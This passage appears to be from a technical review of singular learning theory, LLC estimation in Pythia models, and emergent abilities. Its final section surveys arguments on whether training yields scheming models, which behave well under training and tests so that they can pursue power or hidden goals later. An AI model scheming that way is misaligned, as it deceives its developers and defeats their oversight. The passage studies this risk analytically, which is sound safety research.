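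The circuit forms over the third and fourth stages, which together last 10,500 steps, a fifth of the whole run, so its formation is not very sudden when measured in training steps. These stages look narrow mainly because researchers usually plot training time on a logarithmic scale. The LLC rises by about 58 over the whole run, with 49 of that in the first two stages and only 7 in the two circuit stages, which is less than one might expect from the attention the circuit has received. Someone who chose which stage to study by the size of the change in the LLC would have chosen the one in which the model learns token frequencies.

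### When the LLC falls

After the regression model has learned to use the earlier pairs, its LLC falls by 56 over the third and fourth stages, while its loss falls by only 0.12. These two stages take up more than half of the training run. A developer watching the loss would see almost no change, but the model's predictions get worse on problems with unusually large inputs while continuing to improve slightly on typical ones.

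Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that part of the fall comes from changes in the network's last normalisation layer, which rescales the internal values before the output. A large fraction of the weights in this layer shrink to zero, so the output depends on only a few internal directions. Many other weights can then change without affecting the output, which lowers the LLC. The researchers have no explanation for the smaller fall in the language model's third stage.

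If the explanation is right, the network became simpler and less robust at the same time, so a lower LLC does not necessarily mean a better solution. The LLC was estimated on typical problems, and a network can lower that estimate by dropping whatever it needs only for rare ones.

The stages in which the LLC falls also do not fit the free-energy account of phase transitions, in which the loss falls as the LLC rises. When both fall, a Bayesian learner would have favored the later solution from the start (ignoring the smaller terms), which suggests that gradient descent took a long time to reach it. The same applies to the fall in the LLC that Cullen and colleagues saw during grokking. Hoogland and colleagues list a theoretical account of such stages as an open problem.

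### How good is the match?

Most of the LLC stages coincide with an interpretable change. Similar stages appeared when Hoogland and colleagues retrained the networks from different random weights. Measures based on the Hessian did not show clear boundaries between stages in the regression model. Researchers can compute the LLC without knowing what the network will eventually learn, which is an advantage over the progress measures that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition.

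However, Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes in the model after they already knew the stages. A transformer changes in many ways during training, and with enough measurements one would probably find something to report in almost any long interval. Some of the changes, such as the development of the previous-token heads, also cross the boundaries between stages. The LLC is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, but most checkpoints come from the middle of training, so Hoogland and colleagues had to use a strong pull towards the checkpoint to get stable estimates. They describe the evidence as suggestive and leave to future work the question of whether the changes in the LLC and the changes in structure are causally connected.

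### The LLC of a single attention head

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) introduced *refined* LLCs because a single LLC for the whole network cannot show which part is changing. One version lets the weights of a single attention head vary while holding all other weights fixed. Another measures the loss on only one kind of text, such as computer code. In a two-layer attention-only transformer, the refined LLCs of individual heads diverged during training as the heads took on different roles.

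Refined values do not add up to the LLC of the whole network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) illustrate this in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* with the loss (u + v)², which has an LLC of ½. If u and v belong to different components, each component has a refined LLC of ½ when the other is fixed, so the refined values add up to twice the joint LLC.

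In the other example, either of two components can compensate for the loss of the other. Let the output be a + b − ab, with both a and b equal to 1. The output is 1 and stays at 1 if we set either a or b to zero, but falls to 0 if we set both to zero. If u and v are the changes in a and b, the squared error is u²v². When either change is fixed at zero, the error is always zero, so the refined LLC of each component is 0, although the joint LLC is ½. Removing one component at a time would be just as misleading, because it would also suggest that neither component does anything.

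### A bracket-matching circuit in Pythia-1B

The results on small transformers leave open whether the LLC can locate a mechanism in a model of realistic size. Ji and colleagues tested this on Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, using all 154 checkpoints that its developers released from the whole of training. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. Ji and colleagues studied all 144 of these components at every checkpoint.

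The researchers chose bracket matching as the task. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only correct closing bracket is "}", because "{" is the last bracket still open. A program can solve the task by adding each opening bracket to a list, called a *stack*, and removing the latest one when it closes. Researchers therefore know exactly what a good solution must track.

Pythia-1B learned the task only partly. At the end of training, its most likely next token was the correct closing bracket 59.5% of the time. In most of the other cases, it was a new opening bracket, which is usually legal. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four types of closing bracket, the correct one ranked first 86% of the time.

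To find the circuit without the LLC, they removed components one by one, measured the effect on the predictions, and traced which components pass information to which others. They found 26 components in five groups, which encode the tokens, update the stack, read off the type of bracket required, convert it into a closing bracket, and adjust the final prediction. Removing the internal directions that represent the stack cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at around 60%.

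### What the estimator measures

Ji and colleagues then moved the weights of each component a small distance r in random directions and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. They expressed the change as a *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. For small distances, the average change follows

K(r) ≈ A·r² + B·r⁴,

with no odd powers because steps in opposite directions are equally likely. The coefficient A is the component's *Fisher trace* (half the sum of its curvatures in every direction), which comes from the Fisher information. B measures the departure from a simple parabola.

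They accepted a move only if the predictions stayed almost the same, and one requirement was a KL divergence of at most 0.02. Within this region, the r² term accounted for nearly all of the change, matching it to within 0.04% at a distance of 2.5% of the typical size of a weight. SLT differs from older theories partly in handling directions where the loss rises more slowly than a parabola, but such effects hardly showed up here.

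When the loss is a parabola in every direction, a formula gives the LLC estimate exactly. A direction with curvature μ contributes

½ · sμ / (1 + sμ),

where the setting s is larger when the sampler favours low loss more strongly or may move further. With s = 1,000, a curvature of 1 contributes almost ½, a curvature of 0.001 contributes ¼, and a curvature of one in a million contributes only 0.0005. So at large s the estimate roughly counts the directions with curvature above 1/s. At small s every contribution is proportional to μ, and the estimate becomes a multiple of the Fisher trace.

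Ideally, the count would level off at the LLC as s increases. In Pythia-1B it kept growing, by a factor of about 16 as s rose from 10⁴ to 10⁶, because the model has directions of every degree of curvature, with no gap between those that matter and those that don't. Lakkapragada's experiments with polynomials had the same difficulty, in that the estimate depended on the sampler's resolution. At this scale there may be no practical setting that gives a definitive LLC for a component.

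### A correlation that the whole model shares

If geometry reveals mechanisms, a component's Fisher trace should change when its importance for the task changes. Ji and colleagues measured a component's importance by setting its output to zero and recording how far the predictions moved. For each component, they ranked the changes in Fisher trace and in importance from one checkpoint to the next, so that a few extreme values could not dominate. They then removed whatever they could predict from the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step, and correlated what remained. This *partial rank correlation* had a median of 0.51 over the 144 components and was positive for 97% of them.

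This correlation is weaker evidence that the two descriptions agree than it appears, because most of it comes from a trend shared across the model's components. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own record of importance with the median record of all the components, the median correlation was 0.50. With the record of a randomly chosen other component, it was still 0.26. A component's own record gave a higher correlation than these substitutes for 82% of components, so the Fisher trace does contain some information specific to individual components.

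Such a trend can arise because both measurements depend on the rest of the network. If later layers begin to respond more strongly to their inputs, then slightly changing a component's weights or removing its output will have a larger effect, and the same will be true of many other components. To measure this dependence, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one. On average, changes in the later layers accounted for 44% of the change in a component's Fisher trace, changes in the earlier layers for 35%, and changes in the component's own weights for only 21%.

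Two other measurements were more specific. The *gain Fisher* measures how sensitive the predictions are to a slight scaling of a component's whole output. The count of constrained directions is the LLC estimate at a large value of s. The table gives the median correlations for changes between neighbouring checkpoints.

| Measurement | With the component's own importance | With the median importance of all components |
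|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The figure of 0.97 is less remarkable than it looks, because scaling an output down slightly and setting it to zero are weak and strong versions of the same intervention. The count is closer to what SLT is about, but its correlation was only 0.09 for components inside the bracket circuit, where it would be most useful, compared with 0.47 for those outside. The proposed explanation is that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the task already constrains, so the number of such directions hardly changes.

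The eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another's removal, so removing all eight does far more damage than the sum of their separate effects. The sum of their Fisher traces correlated with the sum of their separate effects (0.71), but hardly at all with the effect of removing them together (0.03).

At the final checkpoint, the LLC estimates ranked the components by importance fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64, but the correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in ordinary text. The two correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when Ji and colleagues moved all the weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their typical size. In theory the LLC does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but these estimates gave nearly the same ranking as the Fisher trace, which does depend on it. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model, one artificial task and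 one main batch of inputs.

### How far the sampler moves the weights

Most work on the LLC uses the sampler of Lau and colleagues, which takes noisy steps while pulling the weights back towards their trained values. Ji and colleagues ran it on Pythia-1B with the standard software's settings, at four checkpoints, on both single components and the whole model. None of the 48 runs with the smaller step size ended in the region where the model's predictions are preserved. At the median, the weights had moved by about three times their typical size, and the predictions had changed by a KL divergence of 1.56, nearly 80 times the limit for that region.

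The noise is the main cause. Each step adds noise with a variance of η, the step size, so after s steps a weight has typically moved by about √(ηs). With η = 0.00001 and 160 steps, that is 0.04, which is larger than most of the model's weights. The standard pull is far too weak to prevent this. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights within 5% of their typical size would take a pull about 7,000 times as strong. At that strength, however, the pull and the noise determine where the sampler goes, and the loss has almost no influence.

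Most of the estimates in this test were negative and so cannot be right. The sampler's noise scattered the weights, but its gradient steps also trained the model on the batch of brackets. For the whole model at the final checkpoint, the loss on closing brackets fell from 1.38 to 0.81, so the loss was lower around the checkpoint than at it. This part of the problem may be milder in other applications, because Pythia's training data was general text. Its weights are therefore far from a minimum of the loss on brackets alone, which made that loss unusually easy for the sampler to reduce.

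The distant samples also carried some information. In a separate run with much weaker settings, the estimates partly followed the development of an internal signal that records how far back the last open bracket is (partial correlation 0.46), and they tracked it better than any measurement confined to the safe region. But the correlation between changes at neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02, so the estimates followed the signal's slow growth and not the timing of its steps.

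### Earlier results on large models

These findings bear on two uses of SLT in models with billions of weights. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, estimated the LLC of Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights, and compared it with how far they could compress each model. A simple argument connects the two. Rounding the weights to a grid with spacing h treats all the weights in a cell of volume h^d as the same, where d is the number of weights. For the rounding to do little harm, the cell should fit inside the region where the loss rises by less than ε, which has a volume of about ε^λ. Setting the volumes equal gives the number of bits needed for each weight:

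log₂(1/h) ≈ (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

A model with a higher LLC should therefore need a finer grid. Urdshals and colleagues rounded the weights at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000 and found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. The number of grid intervals rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC, and a linear fit explained 98% or more of the variation among the checkpoints it included. Other loss tolerances gave similar curves. Compressing the weight matrices by reducing their rank mostly showed the expected trend too, although the trend flattened late in the training of the largest model.

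This check is valuable because rounding the weights does not involve the sampler. If the estimates were meaningless, we would not expect them to rise with the number of grid intervals. But both quantities rise during training, and Urdshals and colleagues note that plotting the grid intervals against the training step gives similar curves. The close fit may therefore reflect a shared trend, as most of the correlation in Pythia-1B does. A stronger test would compare models with the same amount of training but different LLCs.

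The formula also does not explain the size of the effect. The LLC estimates were in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With an LLC of 500, a billion weights and a tolerance of 0.5, the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight, but rounding each weight separately takes at least one bit. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the estimates rise and fall with compressibility, but not the formula that motivated it.

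Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the values are unrealistic for large networks, that the estimates change with the sampler's temperature setting, and that the setting recommended by theory is too unstable to use. They therefore compare checkpoints of one model under fixed settings instead of interpreting the values themselves. Their sampler also differs from those that Ji and colleagues tested. It adjusts the step size for each weight, uses a pull three times as strong as the standard one, and measures the loss on the same kind of text that the developers used for training. The result on brackets therefore does not establish that their samples also moved too far, but it shows why anyone reporting an LLC at this scale should also report how much the sampled models' predictions changed.

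Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, used the sampler for something other than the LLC. They worked with a nine-billion-weight *reward model*, which scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give better ones. It had been trained on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. Like many reward models, it gave higher scores to long and heavily formatted answers. On the hard part of a benchmark, where the wrong answer is the longer or more elaborate one, it scored the right answer higher only 42.4% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

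To correct this, Wang and colleagues sampled many slightly altered versions of the model. If the versions that do well on a training pair also tend to do well on the hard questions, giving that pair more weight should improve the model on them. They call this predicted response a *susceptibility* and compute it as a covariance across the samples. They computed it for every training pair, then solved for the pair weights that should make the model better on hard questions and worse on easy ones, where length and formatting point to the right answer. They then retrained the model on the reweighted data.

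Accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on the hard questions and fell by 14.0 on the easy ones, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The method takes its target from the benchmark used to score it, so its result on a separate benchmark also matters. Accuracy there fell by 1.4 points. The reweighting also made the model worse at judging harmless requests that it should answer. Wang and colleagues traced most of this damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by ablation.

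The retraining directly tested the predictions, which would probably have failed if the samples had contained no useful information. The same weights on the training pairs also reduced the bias in related models with two billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly reduced it in a model of a different design. But the method works as long as the covariance between losses points in the right direction, which it might do even if the samples lie well outside the region where the model's predictions stay the same. A successful correction is therefore good evidence that susceptibilities can connect training data with behaviour, but much weaker evidence that the sampler can measure the volume around a large model's parameters.

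## Abilities that appear as language models grow

The best-known claims about sudden change in language models compare finished models of different sizes, whereas the Pythia-1B experiments followed a single model through training. On some tests, small models do no better than guessing, while models above a certain size do much better. Researchers disagree about whether this jump reflects a sudden change in the models or the way the tests are scored.

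### More is different

Steinhardt's 2022 argument about changes in kind borrows from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt expects larger AI systems to keep surprising people with new kinds of behaviour. He calls this *emergence* and uses "phase transition" only for sharp cases.

Steinhardt gave four examples from AI. Storage became cheap (a gigabyte cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990), which made it practical to learn translation from millions of sentences. Faster hardware later made deep networks practical. The language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt without having been trained to do so. The fourth example was grokking. Steinhardt dated the four to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that extrapolating trends undermines itself, because one of the trends is that trends break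 more and more often. So he wanted forecasters to give more weight to conceptual arguments alongside the data.

Four dates are weak evidence of acceleration, and Steinhardt conceded that he may have selected recent cases. The first two examples also concern which methods were practical to use, rather than how one kind of model changes as it grows.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected evidence on that narrower question. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. The paper measures scale mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The table lists some of its examples and the scale at which each ability appeared.

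| Test | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering truthfully where people often err (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

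A model's failure on a test can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on the Word in Context test, even at its largest size, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. But PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times as much compute.

Abilities also depend on factors other than scale, so the thresholds in the table apply to particular families of models and can fall as methods improve. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3 with 175 billion did not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. A method for teaching models to follow instructions at first seemed to need 68 billion parameters, but another group later got it to work with 11 billion.

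### A smooth improvement that looks like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

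| Accuracy on each token | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the whole answer | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.82 |

As accuracy per token rises smoothly from 0.80 to 0.98, exact-match accuracy rises from about 0.11 to 0.82. Below 0.70, the model seems unable to do the task. A small test strengthens this impression, because a model that gets 0.6% of answers right will score zero on 100 questions more often than not.

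Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the smooth fall in loss as models grow. If the loss per token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a constant and α is negative, then accuracy on an answer of length L is about exp(−L(N/c)^α). Increasing L shifts the accuracy curve towards larger models but does not make it steeper on the usual logarithmic axis. For example, if the loss halves with every tenfold increase in N, the curve for ten tokens is the curve for one token shifted to models about 2,000 times larger. Exact-match scoring can therefore explain why scores stay near zero until models are large, but explaining a leap between two neighbouring sizes also requires a loss that falls quickly or a wide gap between the sizes. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as one cause, and they had access to only four sizes of GPT-3, with none between 6.7 billion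 and 175 billion parameters.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tests in three ways whether some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how researchers score them. In the first test, GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answers were four or five digits long, the share that were exactly right jumped with model size. Performance on the same outputs improved smoothly when it was measured by the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or change to correct the answer. With a larger set of questions, even the smallest models got answers exactly right more often than chance.

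"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two scoring rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives credit only when the right option has the highest probability. For one model family, LaMDA, the jumps disappeared when the multiple-choice grade was replaced with the *Brier score*, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. BIG-Bench also has tens of thousands of combinations of task, scoring rule and model family, so some apparent jumps could be due to chance.

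The last test was to create jumps on purpose. Small image networks improved smoothly at classifying handwritten characters, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they scored a point only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

The arithmetic result is convincing because the outputs stayed the same and only the scoring changed. The 92% figure is weaker evidence because it shows which scoring rules the claims came from, not how many would disappear under another rule. For the same reason, the other 8% are not abilities that survived a test. Schaeffer and colleagues write that they do not claim language models cannot have emergent abilities, but Schaeffer went further in an interview with Stanford's AI institute, HAI, and attributed the mirage entirely to the choice of metric.

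Wei and colleagues had already raised part of this objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They argued that the lack of partial credit cannot fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to score.

### Thresholds in the training loss

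Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their pretraining loss instead of their size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 sets of questions. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on.

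Performance improved steadily from the start on eight of the tests. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in each language, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the exam questions with two continuous measures. One of these, the probability of the correct answer, stayed flat while loss was above about 2.2, as accuracy did.

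The Brier score did improve above the threshold, but only because the models became less overconfident, not because they learned any answers. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25%, whatever the question, has a Brier score of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model that guesses confidently gets a higher score on average, which is worse. The early improvement only brought the models' scores down towards 0.75. A smooth Brier curve, like the one for LaMDA, therefore doesn't by itself show that knowledge grows smoothly.

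Snell, Wallace and colleagues also found, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), that the jumps on MMLU and a test of common sense remained when they scored the probability of the right answer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar result in much smaller models trained to recall earlier parts of a sequence. Larger models acquired each ability after fewer training examples, but models of different sizes did so at nearly the same loss. The smallest model was an exception on one measure.

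These results contradict the claim that better scoring always removes the threshold. However, performance in Du and colleagues' experiment starts to rise at the threshold and climbs gradually, rather than jumping. The threshold of 2.2 applies only to that experiment, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. Loss is also an average over all the text, so a threshold in the loss doesn't show what changed in the network.

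### The same model, trained again

Nearly all of these comparisons use one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, instead trained many models of the same size, changing only the *random seed*, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

Suppose each training run produces a model that scores either 0% or 90% on a task. Across five increasing model sizes, the chance of scoring 90% rises steadily from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, so the average score rises from 9% to 81%. But a developer who trains only one model of each size might get scores of 0%, 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, which would look like a threshold at the fourth size. Another developer using different random seeds might see a threshold at the second.

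Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in small transformers trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one low and one high. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually. By choosing among seeds, they could produce either a sharp jump or a nearly straight line from the same kind of model and the same data.

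There was also a real threshold at three layers, a smaller size than the apparent threshold. No model with fewer layers generalised to longer numbers. At three layers, successful models appeared suddenly as a separate cluster, rather than splitting off gradually from the failures. Most three-layer runs still failed, so someone who trained only one model would probably have concluded that the task needed a bigger one.

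Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match scoring with a measure that changes continuously, the loss on the worst token in each answer. The two clusters remained, so exact-match scoring had not produced them.

Training a large language model 80 times would cost far too much, so the researchers ran a more realistic test on Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all of the 80 restarts of the half-billion-parameter model scored about 0%. At 10%, the scores split into two clusters, and above 20%, every restart scored around 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. Every restart of a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with only the 10% mixture.

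This shows that the effect can occur in a real language model, but the ability involved is modest. A model scores 0% when it doesn't produce a valid multiple-choice answer, so the two clusters mostly separate models that relearned the format from models that didn't. Nobody has published enough repeated runs to know whether seeds matter as much when a developer trains a frontier model from scratch.

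In another experiment, the two clusters were two rules for turning English statements into questions. Small models learned the task from examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. Researchers then tested them on new sentences for which the two rules gave different questions. Most of the six-layer models followed the correct rule every time, but some followed the crude one every time, although all had seen the same kind of data. So a training run can end at one function that fits the examples even when most runs end at another.

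### What changes inside the model

Zhao and colleagues compared models at the end of training. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used training checkpoints to find when each ability appeared. They studied Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, which is what induction heads do.

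Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. Models of the same size learned it at widely different times, though larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. An ability can therefore seem to depend on size because, if every model stops after the same number of steps, the larger ones are more likely to have learned it by then.

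Baherwani and colleagues then tested what caused the jump. They took the last checkpoint before it and made its attention heads attend to the same positions as the heads in the next checkpoint, leaving everything else unchanged. Replacing the attention patterns of the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could therefore already do nearly everything the task required except attend to the right positions. The researchers picked the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the result shows that the new patterns were enough to produce the ability on that prompt. It doesn't rule out other changes between the two checkpoints.

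Baherwani and colleagues reproduced the jumps in a small artificial problem where they knew the right pattern. The model received 16 random bits and had to produce 16 more, each the parity of three of the originals. The total loss fell in steps, and each step came when the model found the three bits that determined one of the outputs. When the researchers nudged the attention heads towards the correct positions from the start, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. The delay came from searching for a rare pattern, because attending to only one or two of the right bits does not help predict a parity.

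This is better evidence of a real change than any plot of scores against model size, because Baherwani and colleagues identified a mechanism and intervened on it. The change is still a phase change only in the loose sense, and they studied simple tasks in models far smaller than current ones.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

Loss follows smooth trends, so developers can forecast it well. Forecasting an ability is hardest when every existing model is at chance, because the scores then contain no trend to extend. Snell and colleagues found a way to obtain one. A model that fails a task when given a few examples in its prompt may succeed after *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training on that task. Fine-tuning moves the threshold towards weaker models, and more fine-tuning data moves it further. The method works backwards from this:

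1. Take checkpoints of a model that is still at chance on the task, and note the pretraining loss L of each.
2. Fine-tune each checkpoint on different amounts of task data, D, and measure its performance.
3. Fit the results with a line that is flat until the loss falls to a threshold E and then rises, A·max(E − L, 0) + B, where A and B are constants.
4. Let the threshold depend on the amount of data through E(D) = k·(log D)^a + C, and fit k, a and C at the same time.
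5. Extend the curve for E(D) down to the handful of examples that would fit in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues tested this method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems. The predicted loss thresholds were within 0.1 of the true ones. In some cases, models trained with as little as a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared were enough to make the prediction.

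A fourfold lead is useful but short. In Wei and colleagues' data, GPT-3-style models went from guessing on MMLU to scoring well above chance over a 30- to 50-fold increase in compute. An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in compute, because the loss of a large model falls slowly. Snell and colleagues tested the method on abilities that had already appeared in public models, so they knew there was a threshold to find. To forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would first have to think of it and then collect examples to train on. If seeds matter as much as Zhao and colleagues suggest, the forecast should give a probability of success at each size instead of a single threshold.

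Other researchers look for progress that doesn't show up in ordinary scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a method that has a model attempt a problem until it succeeds. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts would score zero on a normal test, but PassUntil can measure that rate and how it grows. A 2026 method called rBridge measures a small model's loss on a task, giving more weight to the steps that matter in a stronger model's reasoning.

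*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on such extrapolation, which uses the pretraining loss of small models to predict how well larger models do on particular tasks. After a suitable transformation, the relationship was close to a straight line in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to the set-up could alter the trend completely.

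### Smooth and sudden records since 2025

Public records show both steady and sudden progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index, and the best score on it rose by roughly 14 to 16 points a year in 2025 and 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. In under six months of 2026, the best score on its Standard harness (the common software that connects each model to the puzzles) rose from 0.5% to 62.7%.

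These records are compatible if the chance of solving a puzzle follows an S-shaped curve as general ability grows. Suppose each point on the index multiplied the odds of solving an ARC puzzle by 2.3. Seven points, about half a year's progress, would multiply the odds by 340 and take the score from 0.5% to 63%. The previous seven points would have taken the score from 0.0015% to 0.5%, which nobody would have noticed. The factor of 2.3 is chosen to fit, so this example shows only that an index can rise steadily while a benchmark score rises steeply. Designers of new benchmarks also look for tasks that current models fail, so their tests tend to start on the flat part of the curve. An index that combines many benchmarks smooths out their separate rises.

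Neither record shows a transition inside a single model, because each combines results from the best models at different dates, which can differ in size, training data, methods and the tools around them. A steep rise on a benchmark can also come from gradual improvement, as in the ten-token example.

A smooth index can also hide many abrupt changes. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis that language consists of many separate skills, each of which a network either has or lacks. If a thousand such skills appeared abruptly but at different times, their average would rise almost smoothly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, leaves open the question of which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes of mechanism. Baherwani and colleagues could answer it for a few simple tasks because they had closely spaced checkpoints from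 repeated runs, which a chart of the best scores by date does not provide.

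## Would a scheming model be simple, and could its complexity give it away?

A *scheming* model behaves well in training in order to gain power or keep other goals later. A capability test cannot show whether a model is scheming, because a scheming model would try to pass it too. Some researchers have instead tried to work out in advance whether training is likely to produce such models. Much of that debate is about whether a scheming model would be simpler than an honest one. If it would be more complex, measuring a model's complexity might also reveal scheming.

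### Many goals that lead to the same behaviour

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger (2022) borrows an analogy from the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A child has inherited a large company and must hire someone to run it. Among the candidates, saints want to help the child, sycophants want to look as if they are helping, and schemers want the company for their own purposes. At the interview, a schemer behaves just like a saint. Hubinger argues that a scheming model and an aligned one are just as hard to tell apart in training, so the training data cannot favour one over the other. Which one training produces then depends on its *inductive biases*, its tendencies to pick some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

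Because researchers understand these biases poorly, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* considers two possibilities. In one, the order in which a network learns things affects the final model. The network might first pick up rough goals that only resemble what the developers want, and a small change to the weights could then make those goals long-term. If the model understands that it is in training, a long-term goal gives it a reason to behave well until training is over.

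If the order in which a model learns things doesn't matter, training finds whatever solution its biases favour overall. Hubinger divides the complexity of a solution into three parts: the model's knowledge of the world, its ability to plan, and its goal. He argues that the goal determines which solution is simpler, because an aligned model needs a goal that closely matches the developers' intentions, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal, including a very simple one. A bias towards quick computation would work against scheming, because a schemer has to think about its situation as well as the task.

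In a reply to Hubinger, Robert Kirk disputed the claim about goals. He argued that for a schemer to behave well on purpose, its knowledge of the world must already include what the developers want. An aligned model with the same knowledge could simply point to that information. Picking one concept out of a million takes only about 20 bits, however complicated the concept is. Kirk later accepted Hubinger's position for the case where simplicity is the only bias and the order of learning doesn't matter. His objection still seems relevant to language models because, before developers train them to be helpful, they learn a great deal from ordinary text about what people want.

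Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) distinguishes two versions of what he calls the counting argument. In the strict version, a non-scheming model needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training, while a schemer could do well with a very wide range of goals, so training will probably select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a hazy version, which says that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still do well in training, so the possibility deserves real weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid it. He admits that the hazy version isn't especially principled.

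His own estimate is about a 25% chance that a model given standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks will do well in training in substantial part as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs. This assumes the model pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, and is somewhat better than humans. Hubinger gave higher figures off the top of his head. He put the chance of eventually getting scheming at about 90% if developers keep scaling up reinforcement learning (training by reward) in complex environments, and at about 70% if they keep scaling up language modelling.

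### An argument that would rule out learning

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10^430,100,828 functions from problems to answers. About 10^430,096,561 of these get all the training examples right. The share of those that also get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard software to compute. Judging by these counts, the network should fail on new problems, but it generalised.

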